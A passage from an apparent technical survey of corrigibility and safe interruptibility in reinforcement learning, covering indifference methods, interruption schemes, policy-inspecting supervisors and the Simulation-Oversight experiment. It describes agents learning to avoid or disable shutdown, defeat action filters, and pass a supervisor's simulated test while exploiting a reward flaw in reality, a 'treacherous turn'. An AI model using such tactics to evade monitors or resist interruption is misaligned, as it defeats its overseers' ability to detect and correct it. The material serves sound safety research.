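where the sum runs over the possible starting states s. The first factor is how likely each starting state is, given what the agent has seen. The second is how likely X would be from that state under the default policy. The agent's future actions affect neither, so Y is unriggable. For the robot, Y can be "this attendee would have a wristband if the robot always asked for ID", which amounts to being an adult. The robot then has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. Always asking would itself be a poor policy, with an expected return of −1, but the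 robot never has to follow it.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this method in a small gridworld where an agent can ask a parent whether it should become a banker or a doctor. The agent earns 10 for collecting money if it should be a banker, and 1 for collecting a stethoscope if it should be a doctor. In one version, both parents would answer "doctor". The standard agent learned to avoid the parents, because asking would have changed its reward, and went straight for the money. Until it asked, its reward was an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers, so it received 4.9, but under the correct reward it earned −0.1. The counterfactual agent, whose reward depended on what the mother would have said, went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

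With a policy counterfactual, people lose direct control over the reward. The reward depends on what would have happened under the default policy, so an actual decision by the overseer no longer changes it. Suppose the event is "the overseer would have stopped an agent that did nothing". An overseer who never stops an idle agent would then have no effect on the reward, whatever the real agent did. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a process that lets people change the agent's reward while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

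A causal counterfactual keeps some of this control. The designer finds two unriggable events, one to stand in for X and one for its absence, and makes the reward depend on them. At every point in the episode, each stand-in must be no more probable than the lowest probability any policy could give to what it stands in for. So once X is certain, the stand-in for its absence has probability zero, and the agent maximizes the reward meant for X. Each stand-in must also be statistically independent of the reward it is paired with, and the agent must never be able to rule out both.

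For the robot, the stand-ins are "a human checked and found an adult" and "a human checked and found a minor". The robot can't influence either event at the door, so it gives wristbands honestly. At the bar, it serves people with wristbands because a human might have checked any of them.

This method depends on finding suitable stand-ins, and it can make the reward very small. When the robot has given a wristband to someone who looks like an adult and has received no penalty, the probability that a human checked and found an adult is only 2/299. The reward of 1 for serving a drink is then worth less than 0.007 to the robot. If pouring a drink subtracted 0.01 from its total reward, the robot would not serve.

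The third method, corrective rewards, is for agents that switch from one reward R to another reward R′ at a known time. At the switch, the agent receives

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

which is the best value it could have obtained under the old reward minus the value it expects under the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent pursues R as well as possible until the switch and R′ as well as possible afterward. For example, if an attendee with a wristband reaches the bar, the robot expects to earn 1 there, and the correction deducts 1 in advance. Extra wristbands therefore bring no gain, although the robot still serves everyone who has one.

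Corrective rewards need an accurate estimate of the value the agent loses when it is interrupted. In the example with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6, an estimate of 9 instead of 10 would make the action with fewer stops better by 0.5. The estimate also has to match the agent's own expectations, so Armstrong and O'Rourke specify that the designer should calculate the correction from the agent's model of the world, even if that model is wrong. Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility relies on overriding the agent's actions instead of giving it a corrective reward.

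### What an indifferent agent won't protect

An agent that gains nothing by disabling its shutdown mechanism also gains nothing by maintaining it. Armstrong notes in his 2015 paper that an indifferent AI might dismantle its shutdown button if it needed the raw materials. Soares and colleagues prove the stronger result that, under their own correction, an agent writing software for heavy machinery won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button. A larger correction would offset a worse outcome after a shutdown, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the danger.

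The correction has the same weakness. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent could delete the corrective term C without gaining or losing any expected reward. They suggest deducting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, so that the agent keeps a small share ε of it and the correction becomes more stable. But this restores a little of the original incentive. With the wristband robot's numbers, a share above 1/297 would make it give everyone a wristband again.

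*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which indifference makes an agent follow shutdown instructions. The policies that are best when no shutdown comes must also keep the human vigilant, and the agent must remain able to obey no matter what it did earlier. A behavior-triggered monitor makes the first condition harder to meet, because an agent may do better by acting where the overseer isn't looking. Even when the conditions hold, the paper establishes only a weak form of the guarantee and notes that the agent may build other agents that don't obey.

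*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) tries to remove the incentive without relying on an unriggable event. It gives the agent a way to refuse a shutdown or a change of goal without penalty. The reward for each action is the value the agent predicts for taking that action and refusing, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, and later rewards don't count.

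In the earlier route example, the direct path was worth 8.15, and a two-step detour to switch off the monitor would lower that to 7.35. Under Hudson's reward, the agent gets 8.15 for the direct path whether or not a stop comes, and slightly more for accepting one, so the detour would only reduce its reward. Building an arm to press the button on tails also no longer benefits the agent, because an agent that refused the shutdown would still get tails half the time.

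Hudson proves that this does not reduce performance, provided that the agent's actions have the same effects whichever goal it has. Thorstad, by contrast, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have so far greatly reduced performance. Hudson's method shifts much of the difficulty to the predictions, which must be accurate for situations where the agent refuses updates, even though it is trained to accept them. The method also gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking updates if it can do so without any loss to itself, so Hudson advises designers to ensure that interfering with the update channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

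## Interruptions that override the agent's action

Orseau and Armstrong leave the reward unchanged and treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. For a few steps, the agent carries out actions that someone else has chosen, and these appear in the training data as if the agent had chosen them itself. Nothing in an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning causes it to count these steps as a loss.

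*New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts safe interruptibility with the utility indifference of Soares and colleagues. Utility indifference is meant for cases where programmers may want to change an agent's goals, while safe interruptibility is meant for cases where operators may want to intervene in its everyday activities.

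### The interruption scheme

The scheme consists of an initiation function I, an interruption policy π^INT and a sequence of numbers θₜ.

The initiation function I assigns every history a number between 0 and 1. It might be 1 when the agent is at the edge of a cliff and 0 otherwise. The interruption policy chooses the agent's actions during an interruption, such as stepping back from the cliff or standing still. The numbers θₜ, also between 0 and 1, limit how often interruptions occur. After history h, the agent is interrupted at step t with probability θₜI(h), and a new random draw is made at every step.

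The limit protects exploration. If the robot had to step back every time it reached the edge, it would never learn what its other actions do there. The designer therefore starts with θ below 1 and raises it toward 1, so that the trigger eventually has its full effect.

An operator called INT^θ combines these parts with the agent's own policy π, which Orseau and Armstrong call the base policy:

INT^θ(π)(a | h) = θₜI(h) π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜI(h)) π(a | h)

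For example, suppose the robot's own policy at the cliff edge is to step back 20% of the time and otherwise walk on, while the interruption policy is to always step back. With I = 1 and θ = 0.9, the robot steps back with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. Where I = 0, the robot follows its own policy.

### What safe interruptibility means

The best policy for an agent whose actions can be overridden depends on whether interruptions are taken into account. The optimal policy earns the highest return if nobody interrupts, while the int-optimal policy earns the highest return with interruptions included. The int-optimal policy collects more reward in practice, but it also avoids triggers, so it may not be the better target for learning.

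The formal definition therefore measures the agent against the optimal policy. Let V^π(h) be the expected return from following π after history h with no further interruptions, and let π* be the policy that makes this return as high as possible. A base policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy π^INT, there is a sequence θₜ rising to 1 such that

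V^π*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1. The histories hₜ come from the interrupted agent, which follows INT^θ(π). In words, people keep interrupting the agent throughout its training, and if they stopped for good at some late point, the agent would do almost as well as possible from then on. A weaker version of the property requires only that the average of this difference over time goes to 0.

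The earlier example with rewards of 0.9 and 1 comes from the proof that the int-optimal policy can fail this test. Action a earns 1 in either state and takes the agent to the second state, the only one where the trigger fires. Action b earns 0.9 in the first state and keeps the agent there. In the second state, interruptions force the agent to take action b, which earns 0 there.

With a discount factor of 0.5 and no interruptions, always taking a is worth 2. With interruptions, the first reward is still 1, and the second is 1 with probability 1 − θ. Even if every later reward were 1, those rewards would add only 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. The return is therefore at most

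1 + 0.5(1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − θ/2

This upper limit is 1.75 when θ is 0.5, and it falls to 1.5 as θ approaches 1. Always taking b is worth 1.8 for any θ, because the agent never enters the watched state. Always taking b is therefore better at any θ above 0.4, and possibly at slightly lower values.

An agent that settles on b would still earn 1.8 after the interruptions end, although it could earn 2. The difference of 0.2 never shrinks, so the int-optimal policy isn't safely interruptible even in the weaker sense.

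The optimal policy trivially passes the test. A designer could train an agent without interruptions and apply the operator afterward. Passing is harder for an agent that people interrupt while it is still learning.

### Where the interruption enters the update

Q-learning, Sarsa and a variant that Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa all update their estimates in the same way:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α × target

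Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. The algorithms differ only in the target. Q-learning's is r + γ max Q(s′, ·) and Sarsa's is r + γQ(s′, a′), as before. Safe Sarsa replaces a′, the action the agent carries out in s′, with a″, a fresh draw from the base policy:

r + γQ(s′, a″)

The reward r and the next state s′ follow from the action carried out in s, whoever chose it. An interruption can therefore affect the target only through the action used for s′. In Sarsa that action comes from INT^θ(π), so it may be one that the overseer forced on the agent. Once the agent has almost stopped exploring, Sarsa's target is on average

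r + γ[θI(s′) Q(s′, π^INT) + (1 − θI(s′)) max Q(s′, ·)]

where Q(s′, π^INT) is the average value of the actions that the interruption policy takes. The term with θI(s′) lets the interruption in. If the forced actions are worse than the agent's own, this term lowers the value of any action that leads to a watched state.

In the two-state example, suppose an agent has learned the correct values for a world without interruptions. In the second state, a is worth 2 and b is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent moves from the first state to the second, and the overseer forces it to take b.

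| Algorithm | Next action used in the target | Target for the move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | a, which has the highest value | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Sarsa | b, which the overseer forced | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Safe Sarsa | a, drawn from the agent's own policy | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |

Safe Sarsa sometimes draws b while exploring, but less often as exploration declines. If θ is held at one half, Sarsa's target is 1.5 on half of the moves and 2 on the rest, so its estimate drops toward 1.75, then falls further because the value of the second state is also falling. Sarsa eventually chooses to stay, which it values at 1.8. Q-learning still values moving at 2 and staying at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so it moves. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible under certain conditions on exploration and learning rates, and that Sarsa is not.

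Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to off-policy versus on-policy learning. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that it depends instead on whether the next action in the target comes from the agent's own policy or from what happened after the overseer stepped in. The paper's Virtual Sarsa, which uses the same idea as Safe Sarsa, learns on-policy and still converges to the same values as Q-learning. The proof also covers overrides that depend on the agent's whole policy.

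### Why the trigger may depend on the state

This result holds even if the agent can influence whether it is interrupted, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem on effective disbelief needs an event that the agent can't influence. The definition covers every initiation function, including one that triggers an interruption only at the edge of a cliff, and the agent may have full control over whether it goes there. The function can even depend on the history, for example on how many requests were denied, because it changes the agent's policy and not the environment.

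The result instead requires that the interruption be an override, that the learning update exclude it, and that the agent still try every action in every state infinitely often. Q-learning estimates what follows from each action in each state. An override changes how often the agent takes an action, but not what follows from it. If the overseer makes an action rarer, the agent learns about it more slowly, but its estimate still approaches the right value. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) calls a learning rule neutral if, given the state, action and current estimates, neither the rule nor the experiences it uses depend on θ.

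The warehouse robot example shows why the override condition matters. A shutdown in the rain changes the result of the robot's attempt to fetch a box, so even Q-learning would come to prefer sorting. If the operator's signal instead makes the robot drive back inside without a box, the training data record driving back empty as a separate action that earns 0. Fetching a box is still worth 1, so Q-learning keeps sending the robot out. Leike and colleagues draw the same contrast between overriding an agent's action and forcing the agent to stay where it is.

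The training data must also record the action that the agent carried out. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning takes account of some overrides if it is instead trained on the action the agent proposed. In the two-state example, such a record would show action a earning 0 in half of the visits to the second state. Q-learning would then value moving at no more than 1.75 and would stay in the first state.

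Langlois and Everitt note that an agent whose training ignores overrides won't learn to avoid damaging itself, because a damaged motor, like an override, can make a robot do something other than what its policy selected.

An override of one agent can also change the environment of another. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in front, often takes the wheel to brake, but is afraid to do so when Bob's car is close behind. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, even though this loses it a little reward. This can happen even if both cars run safely interruptible algorithms, because Adam's braking overrides only his own car and reaches Bob's car as a change in its environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the problem goes away for simple learners that receive a signal whenever anyone interrupts any agent and leave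 those steps out of their updates. Dropping whole interrupted episodes is less reliable. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows that it can bias a single agent toward interruption.

### The button and the person who presses it

Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ and I are part of the agent, not its environment. Together they set the probability that the agent switches to the interruption policy once someone has pressed the red button, not the probability that someone presses it. With I = 1 and θ = 0.9, the agent ignores one press in ten on average. Keeping θ below 1 protects exploration, but it also makes the button unreliable during training.

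The operator's decision to press the button, and everything else that comes with it, remains part of the environment. If the operator then walks into the robot's path or takes away its boxes, the robot's next states and rewards change. Q-learning treats any lost reward the same way, so the robot could still learn to keep the operator from pressing the button.

Hudson describes the approach as restricted to state spaces that exclude both the agent and the shutdown signals. For an agent that learns a table of values, including a shutdown button in the state causes no problem as long as pressing it changes only the agent's actions. The restriction matters more for an agent that plans with a model of itself, because that agent could predict that pressing the button will stop it from carrying out its plan.

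In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky makes the related objection that the method changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption. It doesn't cover an agent that has never been stopped but works out in advance that it must keep running to achieve its goal. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently advanced agent would have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible. This seems right for agents that plan over long periods, and the proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa don't rule it out.

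Safe interruptibility also doesn't teach an agent to give up the behavior that triggers interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already chosen a correct reward, so the agent doesn't need to learn anything from being interrupted. If the reward is wrong and favors walking along the cliff, a safely interruptible robot will have no incentive to evade the overseer, but it will keep returning to the edge however often someone makes it step back. An overseer who wants interruptions to work as corrections has to change the reward or train the agent on the interruptions in some other way.

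### Exploration and the slow rise of θ

The theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite set of states, with a separate table entry for each state and action. They also assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state. A robot that breaks when it falls off a cliff violates this condition because it can't return to the top. Taken literally, the guarantee would require the robot to try stepping off the edge infinitely often, which the interruption is supposed to prevent.

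Exploratory moves alone don't ensure enough exploration, as Langlois and Everitt point out, because the overseer may replace those moves too. Orseau and Armstrong therefore coordinate the exploration rate ε, which is the probability of a random move, with the limit θ. One of their schedules uses the number n of visits to a state:

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where c and c′ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1. The other replaces √n with the logarithm of the total number of steps. With both constants set to 1, the first schedule reaches θ = 0.9 after 100 visits to a state and 0.99 after 10,000. The logarithmic schedule reaches 0.9 after about 22,000 steps, but needs more than 10⁴³ steps to reach 0.99.

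A smaller c′ makes the button reliable sooner but reduces exploration in proportion. In a state with four actions where the trigger always fires, an action that neither the agent nor the interruption policy favors has probability 1/(4n) on the nth visit if both constants are 1. The agent then tries it about 3.6 times on average over a million visits. If c′ is 0.01 instead, θ starts at 0.99, but the expected number of tries falls to 0.036. That number still grows without limit, as the theorem requires, but far too slowly to help in most practical training.

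Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee. The definition allows interruptions to bias the agent, as long as the bias vanishes in the limit.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also extends the result to an ideal agent that learns to behave optimally, on average over time, in every computable deterministic environment. No real computer could run this agent, but the result shows that even a very capable learner need not learn to resist repeated overrides.

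Neural networks raise a further problem because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave this case open, but they warn that a network might fit too closely to the states that interruptions push the agent into. They suggest training it more often on experiences gathered long after the last interruption.

In an early experiment, Möhn trained Sarsa(λ), an extension of Sarsa, and Q-learning to balance a pole on a moving cart, and ended the episode whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. With these stops, the cart's average position shifted slightly left, from −0.06 to −0.12 for Sarsa(λ) and from −0.07 to −0.16 for Q-learning. Möhn drew no firm conclusion, citing unexplained patterns in the data and possible errors in the code. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, since the stops ended the episode instead of overriding an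 action, and Möhn didn't use a rising θ.

### Policy search and scheduled interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. Their example is policy search, which adjusts the policy directly according to the reward it collects. Langlois and Everitt answer this question for black-box methods, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward. These methods have an incentive to avoid overrides that reduce reward, because they look for the best policy with the overrides included.

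Policy-gradient methods, which make small changes to a policy to raise its return, can leave overridden steps out of the update. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that a fixed intervention policy acts as a mask on the update, so the agent's policy receives a learning signal only from the steps it controls. The signal for an earlier step still depends on later rewards, including those earned during the override, so masking does not have the same effect as Safe Sarsa.

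*SafeExplorer* (2026) trains an agent with a recovery policy that takes over in unsafe states. It proves that its masked update gives an unbiased gradient for the return of the mixed policy, which is the agent and the recovery policy together. In the two-state example with θ at one half, that return is 1.8 for staying and less than 1.75 for moving. The mask doesn't apply to the choice in the first state, where nobody interrupts, so an accurate gradient leads the agent to stay. *SafeExplorer* also bounds the gap between the mixed return and the return of the agent's policy alone. To close that gap, it uses a curriculum for the safe region, where the agent keeps control.

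In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) use a similar mask, but to study what happens after a drone's policy, which has a memory of recent events, regains control. They adopt Orseau and Armstrong's scheme with θ fixed at 1 and add a function that decides when the supervisor hands back control. During training, they mask the overridden steps when updating the policy, but the critic, a network that estimates future return, still learns from them. Overrides in training begin at random times, so the policy has no trigger to learn to avoid. Their best design reduced collisions after an override by 74% compared with a standard policy trained under the same overrides.

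Orseau and Armstrong suggest that interruptions the agent knows about in advance may need a completely different solution. In their example, people interrupt an agent every night at 2 a.m. for one hour. The agent shouldn't resist, but it should prepare, for instance by putting down a heavy box beforehand. An agent that acts as if no one will ever interrupt it again has no reason to prepare.

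## Triggers that inspect the policy itself

An overseer may inspect the agent's policy as well as its past actions, for example by running the policy in a simulation before letting the agent act, or by examining the activity inside its neural network. The agent's chance of being stopped in one situation then depends on what it would do in another.

### Chosen and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt model such triggers with a modified-action Markov decision process. It takes the standard model of reinforcement learning, known as a Markov decision process, and adds a function

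P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without any interference this is just π(a | s). The paper calls π the virtual policy and the behavior that results from P_A the empirical policy.

Orseau and Armstrong's operator INT^θ fits this form when the trigger depends only on the state, since it mixes π with the interruption policy in fixed proportions. But P_A takes the whole policy as an argument, so it also covers a supervisor who reads the hidden activations of a policy network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. It can also represent a worn-out motor, or the errors that arise when engineers compress a policy to fit on smaller hardware. Like any override, P_A changes only the choice of action.

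### Avoiding scrutiny and passing it

An agent can reduce such interference in two ways. A learning algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it favors policies that steer toward states where the supervisor interferes less, for example by hiding or disabling an off switch. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it favors policies that reduce interference in the current state, for example by choosing actions that a constraint allows or by giving the agent's network a structure that only looks interpretable. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

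The word "adversarial" is a little misleading here, because the definition doesn't distinguish between an agent that responds to the policy incentive by disguising a dangerous action and one that responds by giving up the action because the supervisor would block it.

These incentives belong to the learning algorithm, which doesn't need to observe P_A to have them. It has an incentive if it would produce a different policy under a different P_A and that difference would improve its training objective. Under the definition in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the agent is usually the training process, because a trained policy with frozen parameters wouldn't adapt if someone changed the rule for overrides.

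Langlois and Everitt derive the incentives partly from influence diagrams, graphs that show which variables affect which. Kenton and colleagues question this kind of analysis and list Langlois and Everitt's paper among its applications. They argue that the graphs are reliable only if nothing except the agent's decision rules adapts to the rest of the system. A supervisor who tailors the overrides to the agent's policy seems to break that condition. But Langlois and Everitt's main results follow from the equations that the algorithms solve, so they don't depend on the diagrams.

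### Four objectives that come apart

In an ordinary Markov decision process, several common training objectives lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt show that these objectives lead to different policies when a supervisor can modify the agent's actions.

Reward maximization, the objective of black-box methods such as evolution strategies, favors the policy that earns the highest total reward in practice, including the effects of any overrides. It therefore creates an incentive to avoid the supervisor or satisfy the inspection whenever doing so raises that total.

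Bellman optimality is the objective behind Q-learning. It asks for values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, ·)]

in every state, where R is the reward and the average is over the possible next states s′. Proposition 2 of the paper states that a policy and its Q values solve this equation in the modified process if and only if they are optimal in the same process without modifications. The proof is very short, because P_A doesn't appear in the equation. The reward and the next state depend on the executed action a, and the equation then assumes that the agent will carry out the best action available.

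This extends Orseau and Armstrong's Q-learning result to any override rule, however closely the supervisor examines the policy, under the same condition on exploration.

The last two objectives use the average value of the next action instead of the maximum, as Sarsa does. The virtual policy value draws that action from π. It gives the same solution as Bellman optimality, again because P_A doesn't appear in it. The empirical policy value draws the action from P_A, so the values include the effects of future overrides. But when the agent chooses its current action, it compares the values of executed actions and ignores the chance that the supervisor will replace its choice. It therefore learns to avoid states where overrides reduce its return, but has no incentive to make its policy look acceptable.

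| Objective | Algorithm tested | State incentive | Policy incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies and both versions of Sarsa all learn on-policy, yet no two of them have the same incentives.

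The empirical policy value sometimes has no solution, meaning that no policy is optimal given the action values it produces. In the paper's example, an agent with γ = 0.9 can end the episode with a reward of 2, end it with −2, or collect 1 and choose again. The supervisor replaces the third action with the second, but only if the policy chooses the third with certainty. If the agent has any chance of choosing another action, the third action is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should commit to it. Once the agent commits, the third action is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the agent should take the 2 instead.

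That supervisor reacts abruptly to a tiny change in the policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows that learning can also fail to settle when the reaction is gradual. Suppose an overseer is more likely to patrol whichever of two corridors the agent tends to use. The best policy is to choose each corridor with equal probability. An agent that takes the corridor it currently values more, except when it occasionally explores, never does this, so it keeps switching between them.

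### The Simulation-Oversight experiment

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small environment with three states. In the first, called Choice, the agent decides whether to perform a task in a simulation (Sim) or in reality (Real). With a probability of 10%, it lands in the state it didn't choose, which guarantees that it explores both. It then either completes the task as intended or exploits a flaw in the reward function:

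| State | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sim | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Real | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Whenever the agent reaches Real, a supervisor first simulates what the agent's policy would do in Sim. If the simulated action is Exploit, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, even if the agent would not have exploited the flaw in Real. Otherwise the agent may take any action. Because the supervisor never checks the policy for Real, an agent that exploits the flaw only there passes the inspection.

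The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, or about 5 million episodes per run. Each algorithm produced the same policy in every run. The average returns and the shares of aborted episodes below follow from the stated rewards and the 10% chance of landing in the other state.

| Policy | Choice | In Sim | In Real | Average return | Episodes aborted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
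| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 90% |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 | 10% |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | 0% |
| Honest behavior | Real | Complete | Complete | 1.8 | 0% |

For example, Q-learning reaches Real in 90% of episodes, losing 3 each time, and earns 1 in the rest, for an average of 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Evolution strategies earn 3 in 90% of episodes and nothing in the rest.

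Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with the honest policy because they had no values to compare yet and broke ties by a fixed order. Training then made their results worse. In episodes that landed in Sim, Exploit gave a reward of 1 and Complete gave none, so the agents switched to Exploit there. From then on, the supervisor stopped them in Real. Their tables have a separate entry for each state and action, and no entry records that exploiting in Sim causes the stops in Real.

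The agents' next step depended on the values they used for Real. During training, they took a random action 10% of the time, so about one simulated action in 15 was something other than Exploit. The supervisor then let the agent act, and the agent learned from these visits that Exploit in Real gives a reward of 3. Q-learning calculates values as if the agent will be able to take that action, so it values choosing Real at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, although the actual average is −2.6. Empirical Sarsa uses the actions the agent carried out in Real, which are mostly forced aborts, so it values choosing Real at about −2.6 and the agent goes to Sim, where nobody intervenes.

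Evolution strategies needed orders of magnitude more training data than the others, but eventually found the policy with the highest return. Langlois and Everitt describe it as a kind of treacherous turn, in which an agent behaves well while its overseers are testing it so that it can act differently when the stakes are higher. The agent didn't need a model of its supervisor, because the algorithm found this policy by trying many and comparing their returns.

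### Faults that stay visible

Langlois and Everitt conclude that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the most preferable agents here, even though they earn the least reward. Both visibly keep trying to exploit the flaw in the reward function, so the supervisor can notice it and fix it.

The shares of aborted episodes support this. An overseer who judged the agents by how rarely they needed stopping would rank the deceptive policy equal to the honest one. Empirical Sarsa would also look much better than Q-learning, although it exploits the flaw in every episode where the supervisor leaves it alone. A careful overseer could still catch the deceptive policy by its rewards, since honest work never earns more than 2. But the overseer would need to know what honest work should earn, and someone who knew that could probably have found the flaw on their own.

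The visible agents are also somewhat safer when the supervisor makes mistakes. If the supervisor missed 5% of failed simulations, Q-learning would exploit the flaw in reality in 4.5% of episodes. The deceptive policy does so in 90% of episodes even when the supervisor makes no mistakes.

Their main drawback is that, like the safely interruptible robot at the cliff, they never learn from being stopped, so all the protection comes from the supervisor. The approach makes sense during development, when someone is watching and can correct the reward. It is much less attractive for a deployed system whose operators want improved behavior to make stops rarer.

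In much of the research on safe reinforcement learning, agents are meant to learn from corrections. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods that check each proposed action against a model of the system and change those that fail. Training improved on tasks such as stabilizing a simulated quadrotor when they penalized the agent each time the check changed its action. Such a penalty strengthens the incentive to avoid the trigger, but this does little harm in their setting. The check looks at the current state and the proposed action and never passes an unsafe action, so the agent can satisfy it only by acting safely. The check also rejects some safe actions, which the agent would learn to avoid too. In Simulation-Oversight, however, the agent can satisfy the supervisor and still do what the supervisor wants to prevent.

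Agents that ignore overrides also ignore damage to themselves. Langlois and Everitt tested this in a version of Leike and colleagues' Whisky-Gold gridworld, where a bottle of whisky lies between the agent and its goal. Drinking it brings a small reward, but afterward a random move replaces the agent's chosen action 90% of the time. The random moves mostly lead away from the goal, so an agent that tries to go right does so only 19% of the time. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to avoid it, but only these two disabled the switch in the off-switch gridworld.

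A designer can get the right behavior from Q-learning in both environments by recording the proposed action for the whisky and the executed action for the off switch. This works only if the interference in a state depends solely on that state and the agent's policy there. The supervisor in Simulation-Oversight doesn't meet this condition, because what happens in Real depends on the agent's policy in Sim.

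### When the environment responds to the policy

If the training data for Simulation-Oversight recorded proposed actions, the same proposal in Real would sometimes earn 3 and sometimes −3, depending on what the policy does in Sim, so the environment would seem to change as the agent learned. A separate line of research, performative reinforcement learning, studies environments of this kind. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose lending policy changes the credit scores of later applicants.

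Researchers distinguish two goals for training. A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the most reward after the environment has responded to it. It is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more in the resulting environment. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the definition of stability leaves out how the environment would respond to the other policy.

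The policies from the experiment show that a stable policy can be far from optimal. Under the honest policy, the supervisor never intervenes, so exploiting everywhere appears to be worth 2.8, compared with 1.8 for staying honest. The honest policy is therefore not stable. The deceptive policy is optimal and earns 2.7. The supervisor doesn't intervene there either, so exploiting in Sim as well appears to be worth 2.8, and the deceptive policy falls short of stability by only 0.1. The policy that Empirical Sarsa found is stable, because under it the supervisor aborts every visit to Real and no alternative earns more than 0.6.

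Bell and colleagues explain why algorithms that learn the values of actions tend to miss the optimal policy. They prove that if such an agent's values become accurate and it ends up taking only the highest-valued actions, it can settle only on a policy whose actions are all the best available given that policy. In one example, the second of two actions always gives 5 more reward than the first. An agent that always takes the first earns 10, because the environment rewards that policy, while an agent that always takes the second earns 5. A value-based learner that keeps exploring can settle only on always taking the second.

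By the same reasoning, Q-learning trained on proposed actions in Simulation-Oversight could settle only on retreating to Sim and exploiting the flaw there. Exploit always looks better than Complete in Sim, so the agent would learn to avoid the supervisor but not to deceive the simulation.

Researchers in this field generally regard such a result as a shortcoming. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the stable policies that earlier methods reach as suboptimal and calls for an algorithm that finds the optimal one. Basu and colleagues present an algorithm that provably comes close to the optimum under certain conditions, and it earned clearly higher returns than two methods designed to find stable policies. This would be an improvement for a lender, but when a supervisor inspects an agent's policy, a method that reliably finds the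 optimum would also find the deceptive policy whenever deception yields the highest return.

### Where language models probably fit

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods. Langlois and Everitt leave to future work a precise account of how these methods behave when actions are modified, and Bell and colleagues also list them as an open extension. Any comparison with the four objectives is therefore an inference.

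The closest match is probably reward maximization, as long as the monitor reacts to what the model writes. Suppose a monitor blocks some of a coding agent's commands, and the training data contain the commands as the model wrote them. The monitor is then part of the environment, and the update raises the reward the model receives with the monitor in place. The model can therefore learn both to work where the monitor doesn't check and to write commands that the monitor allows. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes the same arrangement for robots. On-policy algorithms have to train on the action the agent proposed, so in effect the agent learns in an environment that the filter has made safe, and it may come to depend on the filter.

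The match is weaker if the monitor inspects the policy in another way, such as testing the model in separate simulations that don't count toward its reward. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) derives a policy gradient for an agent with a safety filter, but only for a filter that doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. Basu and colleagues prove that when the environment depends on the policy, the true gradient has two extra terms that ordinary policy-gradient methods leave out. One accounts for how a change in the policy changes the rewards, and the other for how it changes the environment's transitions.

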